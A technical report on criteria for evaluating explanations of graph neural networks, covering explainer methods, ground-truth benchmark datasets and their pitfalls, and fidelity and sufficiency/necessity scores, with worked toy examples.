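# Evaluation criteria for explaining graph neural networks: correctness, robustness and compactness

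## Graph neural networks and what an explanation of one looks like

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and makes a prediction about it. A graph is a set of points (nodes) and the links between pairs of them (edges). In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. Researchers use GNNs to screen drug candidates, detect fraud and recommend products.

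A GNN outputs a label or a number, but not the reason for it. For example, a model may classify a molecule as likely to cause mutations without showing which atoms or bonds led to that prediction. An explainer is a method that marks the nodes, edges or features estimated to be responsible for a prediction. Different explainers can mark different parts of the same graph for the same prediction, so researchers need criteria for deciding which explanation to trust.

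### From a graph to a prediction

Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. An atom's features might encode its chemical element, and a person's might encode their age and interests. An adjacency matrix records the edges in a table, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else.

GNNs combine features and edges by passing messages in layers. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) splits each layer into three steps. First, the network computes a message along every edge from the numbers at the edge's two nodes. It then pools the messages that reach each node, for example by adding them. Finally, it combines the pooled message with the node's own numbers and replaces those numbers with the result.

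A four-node graph is small enough to work through message passing by hand. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, and d is connected only to c. Every node starts with a single feature, the number 1. In each round, a node receives its neighbours' current numbers as messages, pools them by adding them together, and updates its own number by adding that sum to it.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
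|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 1 | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 | 3 + (3 + 4) = 10 |
| b | a, c | 1 | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 | 3 + (3 + 4) = 10 |
| c | a, b, d | 1 | 1 + (1 + 1 + 1) = 4 | 4 + (3 + 3 + 2) = 12 |
| d | c | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

All four nodes began with the same number, so the differences in the last column come purely from the shape of the graph. A real layer adds trained weights. One of the most popular designs is the graph convolutional network, whose layer Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write as

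$$H^{(k)} = \sigma(\tilde{A}\,H^{(k-1)}\,W^{(k)})$$

where $H^{(k)}$ holds the numbers of all nodes after layer $k$ and $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with two changes: each node also has a link to itself, and edges at well-connected nodes count for less. The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear one, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

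Each layer extends a node's reach by one step. After layer 1, the number at d depends only on d and c; after layer 2, it also depends on a and b, through c. A GNN with three layers therefore uses nodes up to three steps away. Ying and colleagues build on this, since nothing outside that neighbourhood can be part of the explanation for a prediction about one node.

The step after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, a final classifier uses a single node's numbers to label that node, for example to mark an account in a transaction network as fraudulent or not. In graph classification, the label applies to the whole graph, such as a property of a drug molecule, so the network first merges the numbers of all the nodes into one summary. This step is called the readout. If the readout is addition, the summary of the small graph above is 10 + 10 + 12 + 6 = 38.

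Explanations in node classification tend to be connected, because an edge with no path to the target node cannot affect that node's label. In graph classification, the readout collects information from all the nodes, and Ying and colleagues point out that an explanation of a graph's label may consist of several separate fragments.

If we delete edge a–b and rerun the calculation, the total falls from 38 to 28. If we delete a–c instead, it falls to 26. By this crude test, a–c matters slightly more than a–b. Much of the work on explaining GNNs refines this same test.

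### How explainers arrive at an explanation

An explanation is usually a subgraph, a selection of the input graph's edges and the nodes they join. The rest of the graph is the complement. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* that a graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs. A graph with 20 edges already has 1,048,576, so trying every one is infeasible for all but tiny graphs. Explainers differ mainly in how they avoid this exhaustive search.

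GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a score between 0 and 1. A set of such scores is a mask, soft if the scores are fractional and hard if they are only 0 or 1. The method multiplies each edge by its score, so that an edge with a score of 0.7 passes on 70% of its message, and then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X)$$

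Here $y$ is the label that the GNN gave to the full graph, $A$ the adjacency matrix, $X$ the features, and $\sigma(M)$ the mask, where $\sigma$ is here the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression is small when the GNN still gives its original label on the masked graph. Minimising it alone would favour keeping every edge, so the method adds a penalty on the sum of the scores and another that pushes each score towards 0 or 1. A second mask can do the same for node features. The optimisation starts afresh for each prediction, and because a GNN is not a convex function, it finds a good local solution that may not be the best one. PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues proposed a year later, trains one small network over many graphs to predict an edge's score from the GNN's internal numbers for its two end nodes. It can then score a new graph without a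 new optimisation.

Gradient methods ask how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each input. They are cheap, but a gradient can be close to zero for an input that matters. Suppose an output rises in step with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and stays flat after that. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the whole reason the output is high. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

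$$IG(x) = (x - x')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. Dai and colleagues give the formula for node features, with the global average as a possible baseline. Edges between important nodes then count as important too. Researchers disagree about whether gradients suit edges at all. Ying and colleagues argued that they do not, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and an edge can only be present or absent.

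Subgraph search methods test actual subgraphs instead of assigning soft scores. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method of this kind, SubgraphX. SubgraphX starts with the whole graph and prunes it step by step, using Monte Carlo tree search (a technique also used in game-playing programs) to decide which prunings to pursue. It rates each remaining subgraph by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures how much the subgraph adds to the output on average, across many choices of which other parts of the graph are present. Computing that average exactly would be too slow, so SubgraphX estimates it by sampling.

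The explainers described so far are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a finished GNN. A self-explainable GNN has the explanation built in. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write such a model as f(G) = g(e(G)), where the extractor e scores the nodes or edges of a graph G and selects a subgraph, and the classifier g predicts the label from that subgraph. Training adjusts both parts together. The explanation can still be wrong, even though it is the classifier's only input, because the extractor uses the entire graph to make the selection. Building in the explanation can also reduce accuracy, according to Kakkad and colleagues.

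Other methods pass the output score backwards through the layers and divide it among the inputs. A few of these score walks (sequences of adjoining edges) instead of single edges. Still others fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour around one input. *PGM-Explainer* (2020), for instance, perturbs node features at random, records how the prediction changes, and summarises the dependencies in a probabilistic graph.

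### From scores to a subgraph

Most of these methods output a list of scores, and someone has to decide which edges to include in the explanation. One common rule is to keep every edge that scores above a fixed threshold, so the size of the explanation varies from graph to graph. The other, top-k, is to keep the k highest-scoring edges, whatever their scores.

The choice can change whether an explanation works. For example, a toy classifier could label a graph "positive" when its total after two layers exceeds 27. The full four-node graph has a total of 38, so it is positive. An explainer might return the soft mask a–c 0.95, b–c 0.90, a–b 0.70 and c–d 0.60. Weakening the edges in these proportions gives a total of about 28.2, which is still positive, so the explanation works as a soft mask.

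| Rule | Edges kept | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask as it stands | all four, weakened | 28.2 | positive |
| Threshold 0.5 | all four | 38 | positive |
| Threshold 0.65 | the triangle | 28 | positive |
| Top 2 | a–c, b–c | 18 | negative |

The same mask has produced three explanations: one that leaves nothing out, one that is reasonable, and one that fails to preserve the label it was meant to explain. The explainer optimised the score of the weakened graph, which users never see.

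In published tests, experimenters have often used the known correct answer to set k. Ying and colleagues set the size limit to the size of that answer on synthetic data, and to 10 on real data, where no such answer was available. In *PGM-Explainer*, every method returns as many nodes as the correct pattern contains. This makes the methods easier to compare, but someone using an explainer on a new graph does not know what k should be.

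### Keeping a prediction and changing it

Kakkad and colleagues sort explainers by whether they give factual or counterfactual explanations. A factual explanation is the part of the input that most influences the prediction. In practice, methods look for a subgraph that yields the same prediction when the rest of the graph is removed. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction.

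The two questions have different answers for the toy classifier. No subgraph with two edges or fewer reaches a total above 27, so a factual explanation needs at least three edges. Two sets of three edges work, the triangle and the three edges that meet at c. A counterfactual explanation needs only one edge, because deleting either a–c or b–c lowers the total to 26 and flips the label. Even in a graph with four edges and a model simple enough to work out on paper, neither kind of explanation is unique.

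CF-GNNExplainer is a counterfactual method. Kakkad and colleagues describe it as searching for a hard mask that minimises the sum of two terms, one that falls when the prediction changes and one that grows with the distance from the original graph. The objective of a successor, CF², favours a subgraph that preserves the prediction by itself and whose removal from the graph changes the prediction, with a weight α balancing the two aims. Both methods delete edges, which is awkward in chemistry because removing a bond may not leave a valid molecule. Some methods for molecules therefore search among valid molecules for a similar one with a different prediction.

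### The standard test data

Checking whether an explanation is correct requires knowing the ground-truth explanation in advance. This is the subgraph that the dataset's makers or domain experts say determines the label. To have one, researchers usually build graphs around a planted motif, a small pattern that determines the label.

BA-2Motifs, which Luo and colleagues introduced, is the most familiar dataset of this sort for graph classification. Each graph consists of a random Barabási–Albert graph, in which new nodes attach preferentially to nodes that already have many links, with one of two motifs attached. Half of the graphs get a "house", a square with a triangular roof, and the other half get a ring of five nodes. The label says which motif is present. According to *MotifExplainer* (2022), all node features are 1, as in the hand calculation above, so a GNN can use only the graph's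 structure. Sources disagree on whether there are 800 graphs or 1,000. The smaller number may be a training set mistaken for the whole dataset, since *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes 1,000 graphs, 800 of which were used for training. The three-layer GNN in that paper classified all the remaining graphs correctly.

The counterpart for node classification is BA-Shapes, a single large graph of 300 base nodes with 80 houses attached. The GNN must classify each node as being at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house.

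MUTAG is the usual real-world test. Its graphs are molecules, and the label records whether a molecule causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The ground truth comes from chemistry. Two groups of atoms, NO₂ and NH₂, have a known link to mutagenicity, and an explainer scores well if it marks them. Dai and colleagues list MUTAG with 188 molecules, while Ying and colleagues use the name for a collection of 4,337 that others call Mutagenicity, so results reported for MUTAG may come from different data.

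### The running example and the criteria

From here on, this report uses an invented example modelled on BA-2Motifs. The graph has 20 edges. Six form a house motif (four for the square and two for the roof), and the other 14 belong to the random part of the graph. The GNN gives the class "house" a probability of 0.9 when all six motif edges are present and 0.2 otherwise, regardless of the other 14 edges. A trained GNN would not behave so cleanly, but this simple rule makes it possible to compute every score exactly and to know what the model depends on.

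Three candidate explanations compete:

- A is the motif, 6 edges.
- B is the whole graph, 20 edges.
- C is a single edge of the motif.

A is the smallest subgraph that keeps the probability at 0.9, so it is the natural factual explanation. B is the whole graph, so it also keeps the probability at 0.9. C on its own gives only 0.2, but deleting it from the graph lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, which is the effect a counterfactual explainer searches for.

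Researchers judge such candidates mainly by correctness, robustness and compactness. A correct explanation picks out what is responsible for the prediction. A robust explanation stays the same when the graph changes in ways that should not matter. A compact explanation is small enough for a person to use.

Correctness has two senses, which Dai and colleagues warn against confusing. Plausibility is agreement with the ground truth or with what people expect to find, while faithfulness is agreement with what the model actually uses. In the invented case, A satisfies both, because the rule ties the output to the complete motif. A trained model may not rely on the complete motif. A house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge across it, so a GNN that only has to tell houses from rings could in principle use only that edge. An explainer that returned the complete house would then match the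 ground truth but overstate what the model needs. Similarly, *PGM-Explainer* reports that on some synthetic datasets GNNs could determine a node's role without knowing all the nodes of its motif.

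## Correctness as agreement with a known answer

The most direct test of an explainer is to compare its output with a ground-truth explanation. Tortorella (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose or generate a dataset with ground truth, train a GNN on it, run the explainers and measure how well the marked parts match the known answer. This measures plausibility. It also measures faithfulness if the GNN actually uses the ground truth, and most of the dispute about these scores is over whether it does.

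### Scoring the marked edges

A hard mask sorts the edges of a graph into four groups. True positives (TP) are motif edges that the explainer marked, and false negatives (FN) are motif edges that it left out. False positives (FP) are marked edges outside the motif, and true negatives (TN) are unmarked edges outside the motif. Five common scores combine these counts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

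$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Accuracy is the share of all edges that the explainer classified correctly. Precision is the share of marked edges that belong to the motif, and recall is the share of motif edges that the explainer marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The Jaccard score is the number of edges that the explanation and the motif share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them.

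ROC-AUC evaluates soft masks without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, with ties counting as half. The example graph has 6 × 14 = 84 pairs of a motif edge and an outside edge. If one motif edge scores below two outside edges and all other pairs are in the right order, the ROC-AUC is 82/84, or about 0.98. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

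The table gives the results for the three candidates, and for an explanation that marks nothing at all.

| Explanation | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the motif) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (the whole graph) | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
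| C (one motif edge) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0.70 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A has the highest score on every measure, but C ranks far above B on accuracy and below B on F1 and Jaccard. A ties with C on precision and with B on recall, so neither of those measures is enough on its own to rank all three.

Accuracy is the least informative of these scores, because most of a graph usually lies outside the motif. An explanation that marks nothing has an accuracy of 0.70 here. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a motif of five nodes among about 100 others. There, an empty explanation has an accuracy of 100/105, or 95%, and one that marks five nodes, all outside the motif, still reaches 90%.

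ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. An explainer that gives every motif edge 0.51 and every other edge 0.50 therefore gets a perfect 1, even though a threshold of 0.5 or below would return the whole graph.

The scores also depend on the rule for choosing the explanation's size. Many published tests set k, the number of edges the explainer returns, to the number of edges in the motif. Each wrong edge then takes the place of a right one, so FP equals FN, and precision, recall and F1 are all the same number.

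GraphXAI, a software library from 2022 for benchmarking GNN explainers, uses the Jaccard score under the name "graph explanation accuracy" (GEA). It allows for several correct answers by comparing the explanation with each of them and keeping the best result:

$$\text{GEA}=\max_{M_g\in\zeta}\ \text{Jaccard}(M_g, M_p)$$

Here $M_p$ is the mask from the explainer and $\zeta$ is the set of all valid ground-truth masks. Suppose a graph contains two separate houses and either one is enough for the label. An explainer that marks one house completely would score 6/12 = 0.5 against a ground truth made of both houses, but its GEA score is 1. However, GEA can only credit answers that someone has included in $\zeta$.

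### From a missed motif to a bad explainer

Suppose that an explainer marks five edges in the random part of a house graph and none in the motif. Its precision and recall are both zero, and the natural conclusion is that the explainer is bad. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The motif determines the label.
2. The GNN learned to use the motif.
3. No other subgraph could have led the GNN to the same prediction.

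The makers of a synthetic dataset can guarantee the first premise, because they write the rule that assigns the labels. They have much less control over the other two, which depend on training. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, acknowledges that it is not always clear whether the model used the ground truth in its decision.

In the running example, all three premises hold because the example specifies the GNN's rule. But another GNN might base its prediction only on the edge across the house. If C is that edge, it is a complete and faithful explanation, yet its recall is still 0.17 and A's score is still perfect.

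### The objections of Faber and co-authors

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) centred their critique on this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. If a GNN does not use the ground truth, an explainer that describes the GNN correctly will not find the ground truth and will score poorly in the comparison. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) lists the pitfalls that Faber et al. identified, including the bias term, redundant evidence and trivial explanations.

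The bias term is a constant that a network adds to the score of a class, whatever the input. It can let a GNN treat one class as the default. To separate houses from rings, the GNN only needs to detect houses and predict "ring" whenever there is none. That prediction rests on the absence of a house, so no edge in the graph is evidence for it. An explainer therefore has nothing correct to mark, but the benchmark treats the ring as the correct answer.

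Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found examples of this in *DT+GNN*, where they built a GNN whose internal steps are small decision trees, so that a person can read the rule it has learned. Two of the paper's four authors, Faber and Wattenhofer, also wrote the critique. The model learned to recognise only houses and treated the cycles as "not houses". They also found ground truth that contained more than the model needed. On PROTEINS, a real dataset in which the task is to recognise enzymes, the model counted how many nodes represented certain chemical structures and ignored how the amino acids were connected, so any connected motif would be the wrong answer key for it.

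The third premise fails when evidence is redundant. In a graph with two houses, a GNN may rely on either or both. Natural data can also contain redundant evidence. Funke and colleagues found that a GNN's classification of a node can have several explanations with no part in common.

A trivial ground-truth explanation causes the opposite error, an undeservedly high score. If the ground truth for a node always consists of its closest neighbours, a method that marks close neighbours will score well without using the GNN, so the benchmark cannot distinguish good explainers from simple guesses.

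The remaining two pitfalls concern the model. A weak GNN, one that often predicts wrongly, has probably not learned the intended rule, so there is little reason to expect the motif in its explanations. An accurate GNN can also learn a rule that the makers of the data never considered, because its architecture may suit some rules better than others.

Faber and colleagues proposed three benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. In the infection task, a node's label depends on its distance from an infected node, so the natural explanation is the path between the two. The saturation experiment covers negative evidence, meaning parts of the input that count against a class. Negative evidence is hard to evaluate with the usual scores, which record only whether an edge is important, not whether it pushes the prediction toward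 or away from a class.

### A generator designed around the pitfalls

GraphXAI accepted the critique and tried to fix the data with a generator, ShapeGGen, which produces one large graph for node classification. ShapeGGen builds many small subgraphs, each by starting from a motif, such as a house, and adding nodes around it by preferential attachment. It then links the subgraphs so that every node has between one and K motifs within one step. Each node's label is the number of those motifs. The standard version has 1,200 subgraphs of about 11 nodes each, and K is 2, so the GNN has to distinguish nodes with one motif nearby from nodes with two.

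Each node also gets a list of features, some of which correlate with the label and the rest of which are noise. Because the generator constructs the graph and its features, it can output ground-truth masks for the nodes, edges and features.

Counting motifs works well against redundancy because a second house changes the label instead of duplicating the evidence. The generator also has settings for how clearly the features separate the classes and how densely the subgraphs connect, which make the task easier to learn and so help avoid weak GNNs. To detect benchmarks where trivial explanations score well, GraphXAI runs random explanations alongside the real explainers.

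The design still leaves two gaps. First, the informative features correlate with the label, so a GNN could base much of its prediction on them and make little use of the motifs. The ground truth for nodes would then be wrong for that GNN. Second, the published definitions are inconsistent. The label counts motifs within one step of a node, but the node mask includes every motif within the GNN's reach, which is three steps in the standard version. A house motif three steps away therefore counts as part of the correct answer even though it has no effect on the label.

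The GraphXAI team tested eight explainers on the generated graphs and on molecules, and no explainer was best on every measure. SubgraphX came out ahead on the generated graphs, with explanations on average 146% more accurate than those of the other methods. Node masks were more reliable than masks on edges or features. The explainers also did much worse at finding explanations faithful to the GNN when the motif was a house than when it was a triangle. That should worry anyone who hopes to use them on real data, where the relevant structure may be much larger than a house. (The library also scores stability, a matter of robustness.)

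Some of the differences in accuracy may come from the test. Every explainer had to return the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. On the 20-edge example that means five edges, so even a perfect ranking could not get a Jaccard score above 5/6. With a triangle as the motif, the best possible score would be 3/5. Explainers can still be compared on the same graphs, but their absolute scores are hard to interpret.

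### Perfect accuracy with a different rule

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) showed in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* that better data and a well-trained GNN are not enough. They trained three kinds of GNN on four synthetic datasets and chose models that classified every training, validation and test graph correctly. Two of them, GIN and GC, are convolutional, with separate weights in each layer. The third, GESN, applies one recursive layer repeatedly, and its message-passing weights stay at their initial values during training.

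On three of the four datasets, the researchers found a second rule that also gives perfect accuracy, based on the average number of edges per node. In BA-2Motifs, for example, each graph has 25 nodes, and a house has one more edge than a ring. That edge has two ends, so it raises the average from exactly 2 in every ring graph to 2 + 2/25 = 2.08 in every house graph. A GNN can therefore separate the classes without detecting a house.

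The second rule implies a second ground truth, the nodes with unusually many edges, since they pull the average up. Fontanesi and colleagues scored the explanations against both, using ROC-AUC on nodes. They used Integrated Gradients and CAM, a method that splits the GNN's output into a contribution from each node. On BA-2Motifs the scores were:

| GNN | Explainer | Score against the motif | Score against the high-degree nodes |
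|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |

Both explainers get mediocre scores on GESN when judged by the motif alone, but perfect scores under the other rule. The explanations are the same in both columns, so the scores differ only because the known answer does.

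Counting edges proves that the second rule exists, but it is less certain which GNN uses which rule, because the evidence comes from the explainers being tested. Fontanesi and colleagues group GC with GIN as models that prefer the motif, although GC's scores on this dataset fit the high-degree nodes better. They also suspect that Integrated Gradients favours high-degree nodes whenever the node features carry no information, as here. Integrated Gradients' perfect score on GESN is therefore weaker evidence than CAM's.

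The study also uses the reasoning that it undermines. The researchers called GNNExplainer unreliable and did not analyse it further because its scores against the motifs were often close to those of random marking. It may well be unreliable, but its lowest score on BA-2Motifs, 0.367, was for GESN, the model that seems to ignore the motif, and the researchers did not report how GNNExplainer scored against the second rule.

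### Ground truth for molecules

Molecular datasets get their ground truth in one of two ways. In MUTAG, the labels are laboratory results, and the ground truth is a separate list of atom groups linked to mutagenicity. In other datasets, a rule about the molecule's structure determines the label. GraphXAI includes 12,000 molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, and another 8,671 for which the positive class must contain both a fluoride and a carbonyl group.

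Even the first premise is doubtful when the labels come from laboratory tests. A molecule can contain a group that correlates with mutagenicity without being mutagenic, and another molecule may be mutagenic for a different reason. Müller and colleagues describe the NO₂ group as only an assumed ground truth for MUTAG. To deal with this, GraphXAI kept only the molecules whose label matches the presence or absence of five types of group, including NO₂ and NH₂, which left 1,768 of the original 4,337. The remaining labels fit the assumed ground truth, but the selection removed 59% of the molecules, including those with the most complicated chemistry, for which an explanation would be most useful.

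Rule-based labels avoid this problem, since a benzene ring determines the label "contains a benzene ring". If a molecule has several rings, GraphXAI accepts any of them as the explanation. The bias-term pitfall remains, because a molecule without a ring has nothing to mark. It also remains unclear what the GNN learned. It might have picked up on something that usually accompanies benzene rings in the collection, and we could not tell from the chemistry.

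The two kinds of molecular data therefore support different claims. A high score on rule-based labels shows that an explainer can find a known structure in realistic molecules. A high score on MUTAG shows that the explanations match what chemists expect. This helps a chemist decide whether to take a model seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the model.

### High scores that hide what the model uses

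The criticism so far has mostly been about explainers scoring lower than they should. Scores that are too high are more dangerous in practice, because they give people a reason to trust a model they should be checking.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports a positive correlation, on three datasets, between ground-truth scores and scores that need no ground truth. This is some evidence that agreement with ground truth is a fair guide in ordinary conditions. However, ordinary benchmarks are built so that each label has a single obvious cause. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) tested explanations when a label has two obvious causes.

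Zhao et al. created a dataset called MixMotif, in which each graph is a motif attached to one of several types of base graph. A setting, γ, controls how strongly the type of base graph correlates with the type of motif. At γ = 0 the two are unrelated, so a GNN has to use the motif. At γ = 0.7 the base graph strongly predicts the motif, so a GNN can learn to rely on the base graph instead. Zhao et al. trained one GNN on each version and ran PGExplainer on both. A good explainer should have revealed the bias in the second GNN, but PGExplainer produced similar explanations for the two models, and both sets agreed closely with the motifs. Someone who checked only this agreement would have missed the bias.

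Explanations of image classifiers have shown the same weakness. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier of handwritten digits on random labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many explanation methods still highlighted the shape of the digit, much as they did for a properly trained classifier. These explanations looked plausible because the digit stood out in the input, whatever the model had learned. An explainer could highlight a motif in a random graph for the same reason.

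Research from 2026 confirms that an explanation of a GNN can match the human-defined ground truth even when the model relies on other attributes.

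## Correctness as faithfulness to the model

Agreement with the ground truth is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A more direct test is to change part of the graph, run the GNN again and compare the two outputs. This test does not require a ground truth, so it also works on real data.

### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when we keep the explanation and change the complement. It is necessary if the prediction changes when we change the explanation and keep the complement. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) also defines strict versions. An explanation is strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the complement affects the GNN's output, and strictly necessary, meaning that every change to the explanation affects the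 output.

In the running example, suppose that deleting edges is the only change we allow. The strict definitions then sort the three candidates as one would hope:

- A, the motif, is strictly faithful. Deleting edges outside it has no effect, and deleting any edge inside it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2.
- B, the whole graph, is strictly sufficient because it has no complement to change. It is not strictly necessary, since 14 of its edges can go without any effect.
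- C, the single motif edge, is strictly necessary but not sufficient, because deleting another motif edge also lowers the probability.

Checking the strict definitions takes a lot of computation. A's complement has 14 edges, so there are 16,383 ways to delete some or all of them, and the number roughly doubles with each extra edge. Practical scores use only one change or a small sample of changes, which is why they don't distinguish A from B.

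### The fidelity scores

Fidelity plus (Fid+) measures how far the output moves when we delete the explanation, and fidelity minus (Fid-) how far it moves when we keep only the explanation. For N graphs $G_i$ with explanations $S_i$ and predicted classes $\hat{y}_i$, the probability versions are

$$\text{Fid}^+_{prob}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,p(\hat{y}_i\mid G_i)-p(\hat{y}_i\mid G_i\setminus S_i)\right|$$

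$$\text{Fid}^-_{prob}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,p(\hat{y}_i\mid G_i)-p(\hat{y}_i\mid S_i)\right|$$

where $G_i\setminus S_i$ is the graph without its explanation. A high Fid+ indicates necessity, and a low Fid- indicates sufficiency.

The accuracy versions look only at the predicted class. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers, write them as

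$$\text{Fid}^+_{acc}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(G_i\setminus S_i)=\hat{y}_i\right]\qquad \text{Fid}^-_{acc}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(S_i)=\hat{y}_i\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. These versions ignore changes in confidence. With two classes, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as nothing, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full.

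Amara and colleagues also define a variant for users who want to explain the data rather than the model. It records whether the prediction goes from right to wrong, or the reverse. Only the first variant measures faithfulness to the model, and the two can differ when there are more than two classes. Suppose a GNN mistakes a ring for a house, then predicts a third class after we delete the explanation. The first variant counts the explanation as necessary because the prediction has changed, but the second does not because the prediction is still wrong.

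### Probability of sufficiency and of necessity

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, the paper that introduced the explainer CF², takes two measures from the theory of causal inference. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of graphs whose explanation alone yields the original prediction. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share whose prediction changes when we remove the explanation:

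$$PS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(S_i)=\hat{y}_i\right]\qquad PN=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(G_i\setminus S_i)\neq\hat{y}_i\right]$$

For hard masks, PN therefore equals the accuracy version of Fid+, and PS equals 1 minus the accuracy version of Fid-.

Each half is easy to satisfy alone, so both papers combine the two. The characterization score of Amara and colleagues is a weighted harmonic mean,

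$$\text{charact}=\frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}^+}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fid}^-}}$$

with weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ that add up to 1. Like F1, it is low if either part is low. With equal weights and the accuracy versions, the result is exactly the harmonic mean of PN and PS that the CF² paper reports under the name $F_{NS}$.

The CF² paper's results on molecules show why one half is not enough. The paper uses the 2,301 MUTAG molecules whose label matches the presence or absence of a benzene ring with an NO₂ group attached.

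| Explainer | PN | PS | Harmonic mean | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 82.7% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.7 |
| Gem | 83.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 15.0 |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 15.0 |

CF-GNNExplainer, the counterfactual method, behaves much like C. Its explanations are nearly always necessary and almost never sufficient. CF² comes out far ahead, but its training objective is a smoothed version of the same two conditions that PN and PS count, so this is partly a test of how well its optimisation worked. (Gem trains a network to generate explanations.)

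### Unfaithfulness

GraphXAI, the benchmarking library, uses a score called unfaithfulness, which compares the probabilities of all the classes. As Azzolin and colleagues describe it, the test sets the features outside the explanation to zero and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\text{Unf}=\sum_{c}p(c\mid G)\,\log\frac{p(c\mid G)}{p(c\mid G')}$$

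Here $G'$ is the changed graph and the sum runs over the classes. The result is 0 when the two outputs are identical and has no upper limit. Despite its general name, unfaithfulness measures only sufficiency, because the test never changes the explanation.

### The scores on the running example

The example has two classes, so when the probability of "house" is 0.9, the probability of "ring" is 0.1, and when "house" is 0.2, "ring" is 0.8. Deleting A, B or C breaks the motif and lowers the probability of "house" from 0.9 to 0.2, so Fid+ is 0.7 in all three cases. Fid- is 0 when only A or only B is kept, because the motif is preserved, and 0.7 when only C is kept, because it is not.

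| Score | Better if | A (the motif) | B (the whole graph) | C (one motif edge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+, probability | high | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fid-, probability | low | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fid+, accuracy (= PN) | high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fid-, accuracy | low | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PS | high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
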